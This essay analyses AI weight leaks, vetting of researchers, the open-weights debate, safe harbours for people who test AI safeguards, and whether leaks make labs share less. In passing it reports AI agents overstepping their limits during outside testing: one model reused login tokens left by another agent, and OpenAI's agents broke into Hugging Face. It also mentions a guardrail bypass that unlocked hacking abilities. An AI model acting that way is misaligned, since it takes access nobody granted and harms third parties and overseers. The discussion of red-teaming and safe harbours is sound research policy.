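The best argument for vetting is that some recipients are more likely to leak than others. If 490 of the 500 each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other ten, who are careless, each have a 20% chance, the average is again about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 93%. If the lab could identify the careless ten and refuse them, that chance would fall to 39%. How much vetting helps depends on whether a lab can use an application form to tell who is careless.

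LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta announced it, which is discouraging for vetted copies. If Meta had approved 500 people at once, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak in any given week would have been only about 5%. Perhaps Meta approved far more people, or the people it approved were less reliable than this assumes, or Meta was just unlucky. Demand for a model is also greatest when it is new, so the risk is probably highest in the first weeks. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many people Meta approved, and a single leak that everybody noticed is a poor basis for estimating a rate anyway.

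A lab can respond to these numbers by keeping the list of recipients very short, or by putting a fingerprint in each copy, which may make recipients more careful. It can also send out only models whose leak it could tolerate, as Mistral apparently could with Miqu. The formula estimates the chance of a leak but doesn't measure the harm a leak would do.

The formula also implies that each new recipient adds less risk as the list grows. One more copy adds about 0.45 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak when 20 people have copies, but only about 0.04 when 500 do, because a leak is already so likely. A lab with hundreds of recipients should therefore prepare the model as if it were going to publish it. Once it has done that, it has less reason to turn the next applicant away.

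### Who gets onto a short list

If safety requires a short list, the places will tend to go to people the lab already knows, or to universities with their own lawyers and security staff. The lab could easily leave off a good researcher at a small college in a poor country, even one more careful than the people it chose. Reputation is easy to check, but it is only loosely related to whether a graduate student will copy a file onto a laptop.

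The hosted programmes have some of the same bias. Anthropic has judged applications for its science credits partly on the team's credentials and on whether it belongs to a research institution, and only the head of a research group can register for the August seats. The places where OpenAI's July programme began include two prestigious institutions, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris.

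But a lab can take more chances on people who only use its models. OpenAI says it especially wants to give researcher credits to people with limited money and institutional support. If it chooses badly, it loses at most $1,000 in credits and can close the account.

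## Two views that take control from the lab: public release and protected access

Under both hosted access and gated release, the lab decides who may study its model. Some people think labs should not have that power. One group wants labs to publish the weights, so that nobody has to apply for access. Another would let labs keep the weights but stop them from choosing or punishing the people who test their models.

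### The case for publishing the weights

The first argument from supporters of open weights is that access restrictions are weak. Once one approved person shares the file, as apparently happened with LLaMA, the restrictions keep out only people who choose to follow them. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

Public weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without an account, and this has already influenced what researchers study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, observed that most outside testing of safeguards focused on OpenAI's models, which had a huge number of users, and Meta's Llama models, which researchers could attack on their own machines without risking an account ban.

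Finally, a lab that has published a model loses nothing if somebody leaks it, so it doesn't have to vet applicants, mark copies or chase people who pass them on.

This last point is true but limited, because most large companies that publish models keep better ones private, and those can still leak. Mistral was already publishing weights when Miqu leaked. A lab could eliminate the risk only by publishing all its weights, which would make them public just as a leak would. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm the release would do.

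A gate can also be useful without holding forever. If somebody else is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, a gate that holds until then provides nearly all the benefit it could, though LLaMA's failed much sooner than that.

Few people have the hardware to check the developer's claims by running the largest public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed copy takes about 1.4 terabytes, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, suggests at least 64 AI chips for running the previous version, Kimi K3. Although Mozilla campaigns for open models, it admits that most people who hold a copy can't run it, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight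 AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used.

Mozilla also found that none of the 16 notable open releases it counted came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The lack of this information hampers any study that has to compare a model with its training data.

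### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies argued for open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) counted 25 signatories at first. PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and by 2 August the total was 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both keep most of their models closed (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

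The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the rules, so defenders need models that are about as capable. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since it had to use open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

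The signatories also worry that relying on a few closed models makes each one a single point of failure. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier compared this danger to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because so many used similar processors.

The letter's requests are more modest than its arguments. The companies asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely, to give startups and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. More computing power would help universities that can download a model but can't run it. None of the companies promised to publish its best model, so we can infer little from Google's and OpenAI's signatures about what either would give academics. Some signatories also stand to gain, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the many businesses that run open models themselves.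 Tom's Hardware points out that those businesses don't have their own chip programmes to use instead.

### How much a leak adds

The case for open weights is strongest when a release adds little to what malicious people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating this marginal risk. An analyst first identifies the threat and who is behind it, then works out how much harm those people can do without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis.

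Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for using AI to find security flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They found considerable marginal risk in the making of sexual images of real people without their consent, because open image models let people without special skills make pictures of a specific person on an ordinary laptop, and defences were weak.

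The February 2024 finding about security flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions look weaker now. By October 2026 an open model could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

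The most useful comparison for a leaked model is with the best model that anyone can already download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may be tuning them more closely to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

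The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it found that GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), putting the gap at about four months for hacking and six for overall ability.

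These figures give a rough estimate of how much sooner a leak would make a model's abilities public. Suppose open models catch up with a closed model *L* months after its release, and the closed model leaks *t* months after its release. The leak then makes its abilities public *L* − *t* months early, or no earlier if *t* is larger than *L*. With a gap of four to seven months, a model that leaks in its first week becomes public almost four to seven months early. A model that leaks after a year gives attackers little they couldn't already download. If an intruder steals a model two months before its release, *t* is −2 and the head start grows to six to nine months.

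But an average gap can hide large differences between skills. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. ITHome's results for Kimi K3's successor are similarly uneven. Terminal-Bench tests work on a computer's command line, while ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

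| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 65.7 | 74.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 41.8 | 54.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 57.9 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 66.4 | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 58.2 | 100 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra at command-line tasks but is well behind it at attacking software. Part of that gap is deliberate, because Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training to avoid publishing weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This cut the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%. The model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability but did not stop it.

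A leak of one of the best closed models would therefore matter a lot. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run that finished, although nobody had planted a route in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so someone who stole either Astra model would have gained a reliable ability that the older model lacked.

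The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated company had no security staff watching the network, and a setup error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, but this is fairly realistic for a leak, because anyone who holds the weights can do the same. A leak would also remove monitoring. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's view that safeguards and monitoring still stand between such models and real attackers.

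Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If Haigh is right, a leak in December 2026 would give organisations some months less to find and fix weak points. That time is valuable, but a lab that prevented the leak would only delay public access to models with this ability.

As far as anyone can tell, criminals have not yet relied much on open models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This may partly be because OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own customers and publish what they find, while nobody can monitor a model on a private computer.

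### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for one. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

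Amodei disagreed with the signatories on whether openness makes models safer. The letter presents open weights as helping defenders and people who develop safeguards, but Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. In Amodei's example from biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

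As the example shows, the answer depends heavily on the type of harm. A company can fix a software flaw within hours and send the correction to every customer, so defenders may benefit from having the same model as attackers. Vaccinating a country takes far longer. Both sides may therefore be right about different dangers, and we can learn little about biological risks from evidence on hacking.

Amodei wanted mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, rather than a ban. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want restrictions to follow from demonstrated harm. That rule is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but with weights, the first clear proof of harm could come after the developer can no longer do anything about it. Amodei's tests would also be difficult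 to put in place, as the post acknowledges, because they would have to be global and China would have to take part.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains when customers distrust open ones, just as Nvidia gains when customers trust them. Testing closed models as well would at least show a lab how much damage a leak could do, and therefore how tightly to guard the weights.

### Protecting people who test closed models

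Open weights are of little help to a researcher who wants to study a closed model that millions of people use. That researcher needs an account with the company, whose terms usually forbid testing the model's safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. In the one case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund, and blocked credit cards and email addresses the artist could have used to open new accounts. Other researchers told Longpre and colleagues that uncertainty had led people to avoid the most sensitive topics or share results only with friends. The team admits that this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone who gave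 up before starting.

Two American laws make the threat more serious. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computers in unauthorised ways, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how these laws apply to tricking a chatbot, and a doctoral student can't easily afford a court case to find out.

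Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a lab promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. The lab treats the testing as authorised, waives any terms that would forbid it, and speaks up for the researcher if someone else sues. Under the technical one, the lab promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to restore any it suspends by mistake, and never to limit research because the results might hurt the company.

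In return, researchers test only the systems that the rules cover. They report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They don't disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they come across confidential data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

The company can't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI) and found that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved the right to make that judgment alone. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as those that let someone break into an account, and left out tests of whether a model would produce hate speech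 or dangerous advice. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that some of these gaps were oversights and easy to fix.

A company's promise can't protect researchers from prosecution. In some countries, merely generating certain images is a crime, even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for that kind of work.

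A safe harbour also leaves the weights with the lab, so it can't cause a weight leak. But it doesn't help a researcher who needs to study the model's internals.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to sue over it. This saves each company from drafting its own terms, but researchers still depend on companies choosing to adopt it.

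The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more pressure on developers, because signing it is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any. Once the model is on the market, they also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API or on their own premises, so they don't have to send anyone the weights.

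The code includes its own safe harbour. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the protection covers only the evaluators that developers choose, not every academic with an account. Developers write and publish the selection criteria themselves, and the word "adequate" gives them a lot of discretion.

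### Impostors, security and cost

If a lab promises not to suspend researchers, dishonest people will claim to be researchers. Anthropic's trouble with fraudulent educational accounts shows that this is a real problem.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbour depends on what a person does, whoever they are. A criminal who claims to be a researcher will have broken the rules on reporting flaws and avoiding harm, and so gets no protection in court. This is a good answer for lawsuits, where a judge can look at what the person has already done. It works less well for suspensions, because an impostor may already have obtained what they wanted from the model by the time anyone has reviewed their behaviour.

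For that reason Longpre and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation check researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would approve its own people, the lab would give the organisation access keys, and the organisation would answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between like this for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. The lab could still favour friendly universities, so Longpre and colleagues would let the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that distributes donated computing and credits, help choose the partners.

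A lab that won't hand over these decisions could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a quick appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. This would let honest researchers regain access after some delay while keeping impostors out.

Outside testing can also go wrong technically. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a private security firm. CyberScoop reports that in one incident GPT-5.6 Sol reused login tokens another agent had left behind. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and focus them on higher-risk evaluations, which could reduce access for academics with other questions.

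These incidents justify stricter rules for testing, but they don't show that labs should do all the testing themselves. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and outside testers reported the incidents at AISI and Irregular. Testers can also isolate their tests, as AISI did in December by keeping the internet switched off. Most academic work needs much less caution. A student measuring how often a chatbot gives biased advice, for example, is not running an agent that can attack other computers.

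The lab also has to pay people to read applications, answer reports and handle appeals. Longpre and colleagues found that some applicants to existing programmes never heard back, partly because companies had assigned the programmes few staff. Letting universities approve their own researchers would relieve the lab of much of this work, though universities would need staff for it and might hesitate to accept responsibility for misuse. A promise not to sue costs far less, and a lab can make one without setting up a programme.

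## Whether leaks make labs share less

The AI labs that suffered leaks mostly went on sharing as before or shared more, and they gave other reasons for the restrictions that came later. It is still plausible that one careless researcher who leaks a model could reduce access for everyone else, because holders of health data have cut access after breaches. For that to happen, the leak would have to harm the lab, the lab would have to conclude that sharing with researchers caused the leak and tighten access in response, and academics would have to lose something they would otherwise have had.

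### The cost of a leak and who gets the blame

After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent some takedown requests and received an unfriendly letter from two senators. Hobbyists also got the model running on ordinary computers within days, which was free engineering for Meta. Miqu impressed the people who tested it, which was good publicity for Mistral. Neither company is known to have lost customers or money. A leak of a leading model today could do far more harm, because the best ones are so good at attacking computer networks, so labs may react more strongly to the next leak than they did to these.

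None of the labs publicly blamed academics. Mistral blamed a customer's employee, and the Mythos access leak came through a contractor. Meta came closest when it complained that people had tried to get round its approval process. But Meta also said in the same statement, reported by Nellis, that its release strategy let it balance "responsibility and openness".

A lab can become more careful with researchers without blaming them, though. Suppose it has sent copies to 100 recipients and thinks each has the same yearly chance of leaking, equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 60% at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower. If a leak happens within the year, the lab should consider the higher rate about 86% likely, which raises its average estimate for each recipient from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

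Any other lab that hears of the leak can reason the same way if its recipients are similar. One leak could then make the whole industry more cautious, so comparing labs that had leaks with labs that didn't would miss part of the effect.

A leak also gives the lab less reason to restrict access to the leaked model, because once anyone can find the file, rejecting applications for access mainly inconveniences honest researchers. A lab might therefore share the leaked model more freely but become stricter with the next one.

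### What Meta did after LLaMA

Meta made its next model easier to get. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted the licence, including businesses. Researchers no longer had to justify their requests for access.

Zuckerberg later defended open models on commercial grounds. He argued in a 2024 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's closed system, because the competitor could restrict what Meta built.

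Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's open letter *Personal Superintelligence* that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Meta's record of publishing its best models more readily than most of its large rivals.

An analyst asked about the change on an earnings call that day. According to the transcript from Meta (2025), Zuckerberg answered that the company's thinking had not particularly changed, because it had always withheld some models. He then gave two reasons for withholding more. Some models were becoming too big for most people to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and very capable models raised safety concerns. He did not mention the LLaMA leak, which had happened more than two years earlier.

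In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, a major new model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said the model was available through the company's app and website, with a private API preview for selected users, but gave no reason for withholding the weights. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even harder to get than rivals' paid models, though Meta hoped to open later versions.

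Meta returned to open weights that August with Muse Glimmer, a small model with a permissive licence that runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg said Meta could resume open releases now that its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was operating (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026), so part of the gap may have come from a reorganisation. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

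On 15 October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and that it can run on two high-end desktop computers. That weakens Zuckerberg's 2025 argument that the largest models are impractical for other people. But Meta still holds some models back. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reports that Meta had announced a newer closed model days earlier and compared it with the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

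Meta became more open soon after its leak, kept its new flagship closed three years later and opened a version of it within about six months. The leak seems unlikely to have caused the last two decisions. It may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2 by showing how many people wanted to build on its models, although Meta has not said so.

A future leak could affect Meta differently. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. The board could respond to a leak by tightening those criteria, even if Zuckerberg wanted to carry on as before.

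### Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral published some models and kept others closed both before and after the Miqu leak. About a month after the leak, it launched Mistral Large without publishing the weights. This was probably not a reaction to the leak, because Mistral had already been selling access to a closed model in 2023, and a company can hardly train a flagship model and arrange to sell it in four weeks. In April 2024 it published the weights of Mixtral 8x22B, a larger successor to its best open model.

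These releases are little evidence of whether Mistral changed the practice that led to the leak, which was sending early copies to selected customers. Mistral may have stopped, or may have started choosing the customers more carefully, and outsiders would not have noticed.

When outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the company was not sending weights to academics, so it could only have cut hosted access. It expanded hosted access instead, with ordinary customers using another advanced model, Fable 5, by June and 10,000 seats offered to scientists in August. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, but it gave distillation as the reason.

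### The fall in the Transparency Index

A wider measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, did fall after these leaks. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people use the models and with what effects.

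Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators heavily and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been between 45 and 46, so they account for about five points of the roughly 17-point drop.

The team also gathered its information differently. In 2024 every company submitted a report on itself, and many disclosed things they had never published before. These new disclosures caused much of that year's rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 six companies submitted no report, so the team searched for their information itself. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so comparing 2025 with 2024 exaggerates the decline. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its flagship model in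 2024 but not in 2025.

At first sight, the results for individual companies support the idea that leaks reduce openness. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell.

| Company | Publicly known weight leak before the 2025 index | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who gathered the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Miqu, January 2024 | −37 | The index team |
| Meta | LLaMA, March 2023 | −29 | Meta |
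| OpenAI | None | −14 | OpenAI |
| Google | None | −6 | Google |
| Anthropic | None | −5 | The index team |
| Amazon | None | −2 | Amazon |

The two companies with leaks lost 33 points on average, and the other four lost about seven. But the two companies' scores fell long after the leaks, which makes it less likely that the leaks were the cause. In October 2023, seven months after the LLaMA leak, Meta had the highest score of the companies that the index has covered in every edition. By 2025 it had the lowest. Mistral's earlier, much higher score came out in May 2024, about four months after the Miqu leak.

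Mistral's figure is also hard to interpret because the company submitted no report in 2025. But missing reports can't explain all the changes in scores, since Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only five points, while Meta did and still lost half its score.

Meta was also still publishing weights at the time. Wan and colleagues class it with DeepSeek and Alibaba as an influential open developer that is fairly opaque. A company can release a model while disclosing less about how the model was made, so a falling transparency score is poor evidence that academics were getting fewer copies of models. The reduced disclosure does matter to researchers who need the training data.

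### Companies that publish little research

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. They identified all 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They then looked for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or last author was from one of these companies. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last author is usually the person who led it.

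The search found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review, according to the *Science* report reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. But 166 of the companies had never led a publication. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, or about one in 1,000, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*.

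This finding doesn't show that companies are becoming more secretive, because a company that has never published can't have cut back. The preprint also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many labs now announce their results, and it covers startups, so it doesn't measure what Google or Meta publish. A count of papers also reveals little about access to models. OpenAI received 39.4% of all the citations in the study, more than any other company, yet it keeps the weights of its best models closed.

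The study is more useful as evidence that companies can be secretive without having had a leak. Most of the 317 companies have never had a publicly known leak, yet more than half published nothing. Investors don't seem to mind this secrecy, since the correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, practically zero.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that drug companies can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs. In 2017, for example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It patented parts of the design, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays Google to use it.

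### Competition

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had tightened its review of papers and was delaying strategically important ones on generative AI by six months. No Google weights are publicly known to have leaked, so competition is a simpler explanation for these rules than fear of leaks.

Competition can lead a company to publish its models or to withhold them. Zuckerberg cited it as a reason to publish models in 2024 and as a reason to hold some back in 2025. In August 2026 he defended open models again, in an essay that also discussed how the United States could stay ahead of China. Competition therefore explains little about these decisions unless we can also predict which choice it will lead a company to make.

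A more specific version is that companies publish weights when they are behind. A company that gives away a leading model loses sales and know-how, while one that is behind loses less and may win users from its rivals. This fits both Meta's return to open weights after disappointing results and its decision to keep its newest model closed. It may also fit the Chinese labs. According to *Science*, the Chinese unicorns consistently published more papers than the American ones, and leading Chinese companies have embraced open models while leading American labs have become more secretive.

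### Distillation

Distillation, in which rivals train their models on the answers of a lab's model, gives the lab a reason to restrict researchers' access to its hosted model. The risk of a weight leak does not, because the lab can let researchers send as many queries as they like without giving them the weights.

The kinds of hosted access that are most useful to researchers are also the most useful for distillation. Grey-box access includes the model's word probabilities, which researchers can use to study rare failures and rivals can use to train an imitation with fewer queries. If a lab hides the probabilities to stop rivals, researchers lose them too.

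Distillation is also a reason not to publish weights, because anyone with a copy can generate as many answers as they want, with the model's full output probabilities, and the lab has no way to detect it.

OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the US government for help against distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and in September 2026 three US security agencies issued their own warning about it. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes a passage in which Zuckerberg took the other side, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and arguing that restrictions would hold America back.

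All three companies have commercial interests here. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that others want to imitate, while Meta has been trying to catch up. Meta also uses distillation, but it trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its own Muse Spark, which nobody objects to. Still, Anthropic has directly linked its stricter checks on educational accounts to distillation, while no lab has publicly linked a comparable restriction on academics to a weight leak.

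### The June 2026 export-control order

The US government cut off access to two advanced models more abruptly than any lab has after a leak. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

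Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would leave out most university researchers. On the same day another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had given the government their names. The interruption at Anthropic was temporary, and the company has since released newer Fable models.

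The order reportedly followed a warning about safeguards, not a leak. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' guardrails, giving users access to the models' full hacking abilities. If reporting a flaw can lead the government to shut a model down, labs have more reason to choose their testers carefully, and academics who test safeguards have more reason to worry about what will happen to their reports.

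The order also weakened one advantage of hosted access. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In June it treated remote access to a model as requiring a licence. If that interpretation survives, a research group with foreign students could need permission even to use a model that never leaves the lab's machines. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, arguing in part that the department exceeded its legal powers.

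### Labs that had nothing to cut

A serious weakness of comparing releases before and after leaks is that the comparison misses cases where a leak deters a lab from starting to share. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sent academics the weights of their leading models, so their release records would show no decline after the LLaMA leak even if the leak had persuaded them never to start.

The labs that shared were probably the ones least worried about leaks. Meta and Mistral both had commercial reasons to want many people using their models, so their calm reactions may be a poor guide to how a more worried lab would respond.

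Some evidence suggests that OpenAI decided to share less before the leaks. It did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, well before any known leak. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. The report came out less than two weeks after the LLaMA torrent, so OpenAI had probably made that decision before the leak.

However, stated reasons are only moderately good evidence. A lab that tightened access because of a leak might not say so, since that would draw attention to its poor security, or it might cite safety in general while having leaks in mind. Zuckerberg's silence about LLaMA in 2025 is more informative, because he was answering a direct question about open models and was willing to give an unflattering reason, that he didn't want to help competitors.

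It is also unclear how much academics lose when one company closes a model. From April until mid-October 2026, they could not download any version of Meta's new flagship, but they could still use Meta's older models and strong Chinese ones. The loss was small for researchers studying language models in general, but those who wanted to study the assistant Meta was putting into WhatsApp and Instagram had no substitute.

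### How to tell the causes apart

The possible causes should affect different kinds of access, so a record of what each lab restricted would help to separate them.

| Cause | What a lab would restrict first | What it would have little reason to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient leaks the weights | Copies sent to outsiders | Queries, and papers about the model |
| Distillation | Large numbers of queries, word probabilities, unverified accounts | Supervised visits to the lab |
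| Competition | Papers, training methods and training data | Ordinary use by paying customers |
| Government orders | Access for the people or models that the order names | Access for approved users |

The public evidence fits the last three rows better than the first. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, companies disclosed less about their data and computing power, and a government order led to the loss of two models. A leak would most directly explain a fall in the number of copies that labs send to approved researchers, but labs do not publish that number.

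The most useful data would be a lab's dated list of every access request it received for at least a year before and after a leak, with the type of access, the decision and the terms. If leaks affect sharing, approvals for copies of model weights should drop within weeks, while approvals for hosted access hold steady or rise. A slow decline that began before the leak would suggest competition as the cause. A survey of academics could also identify people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

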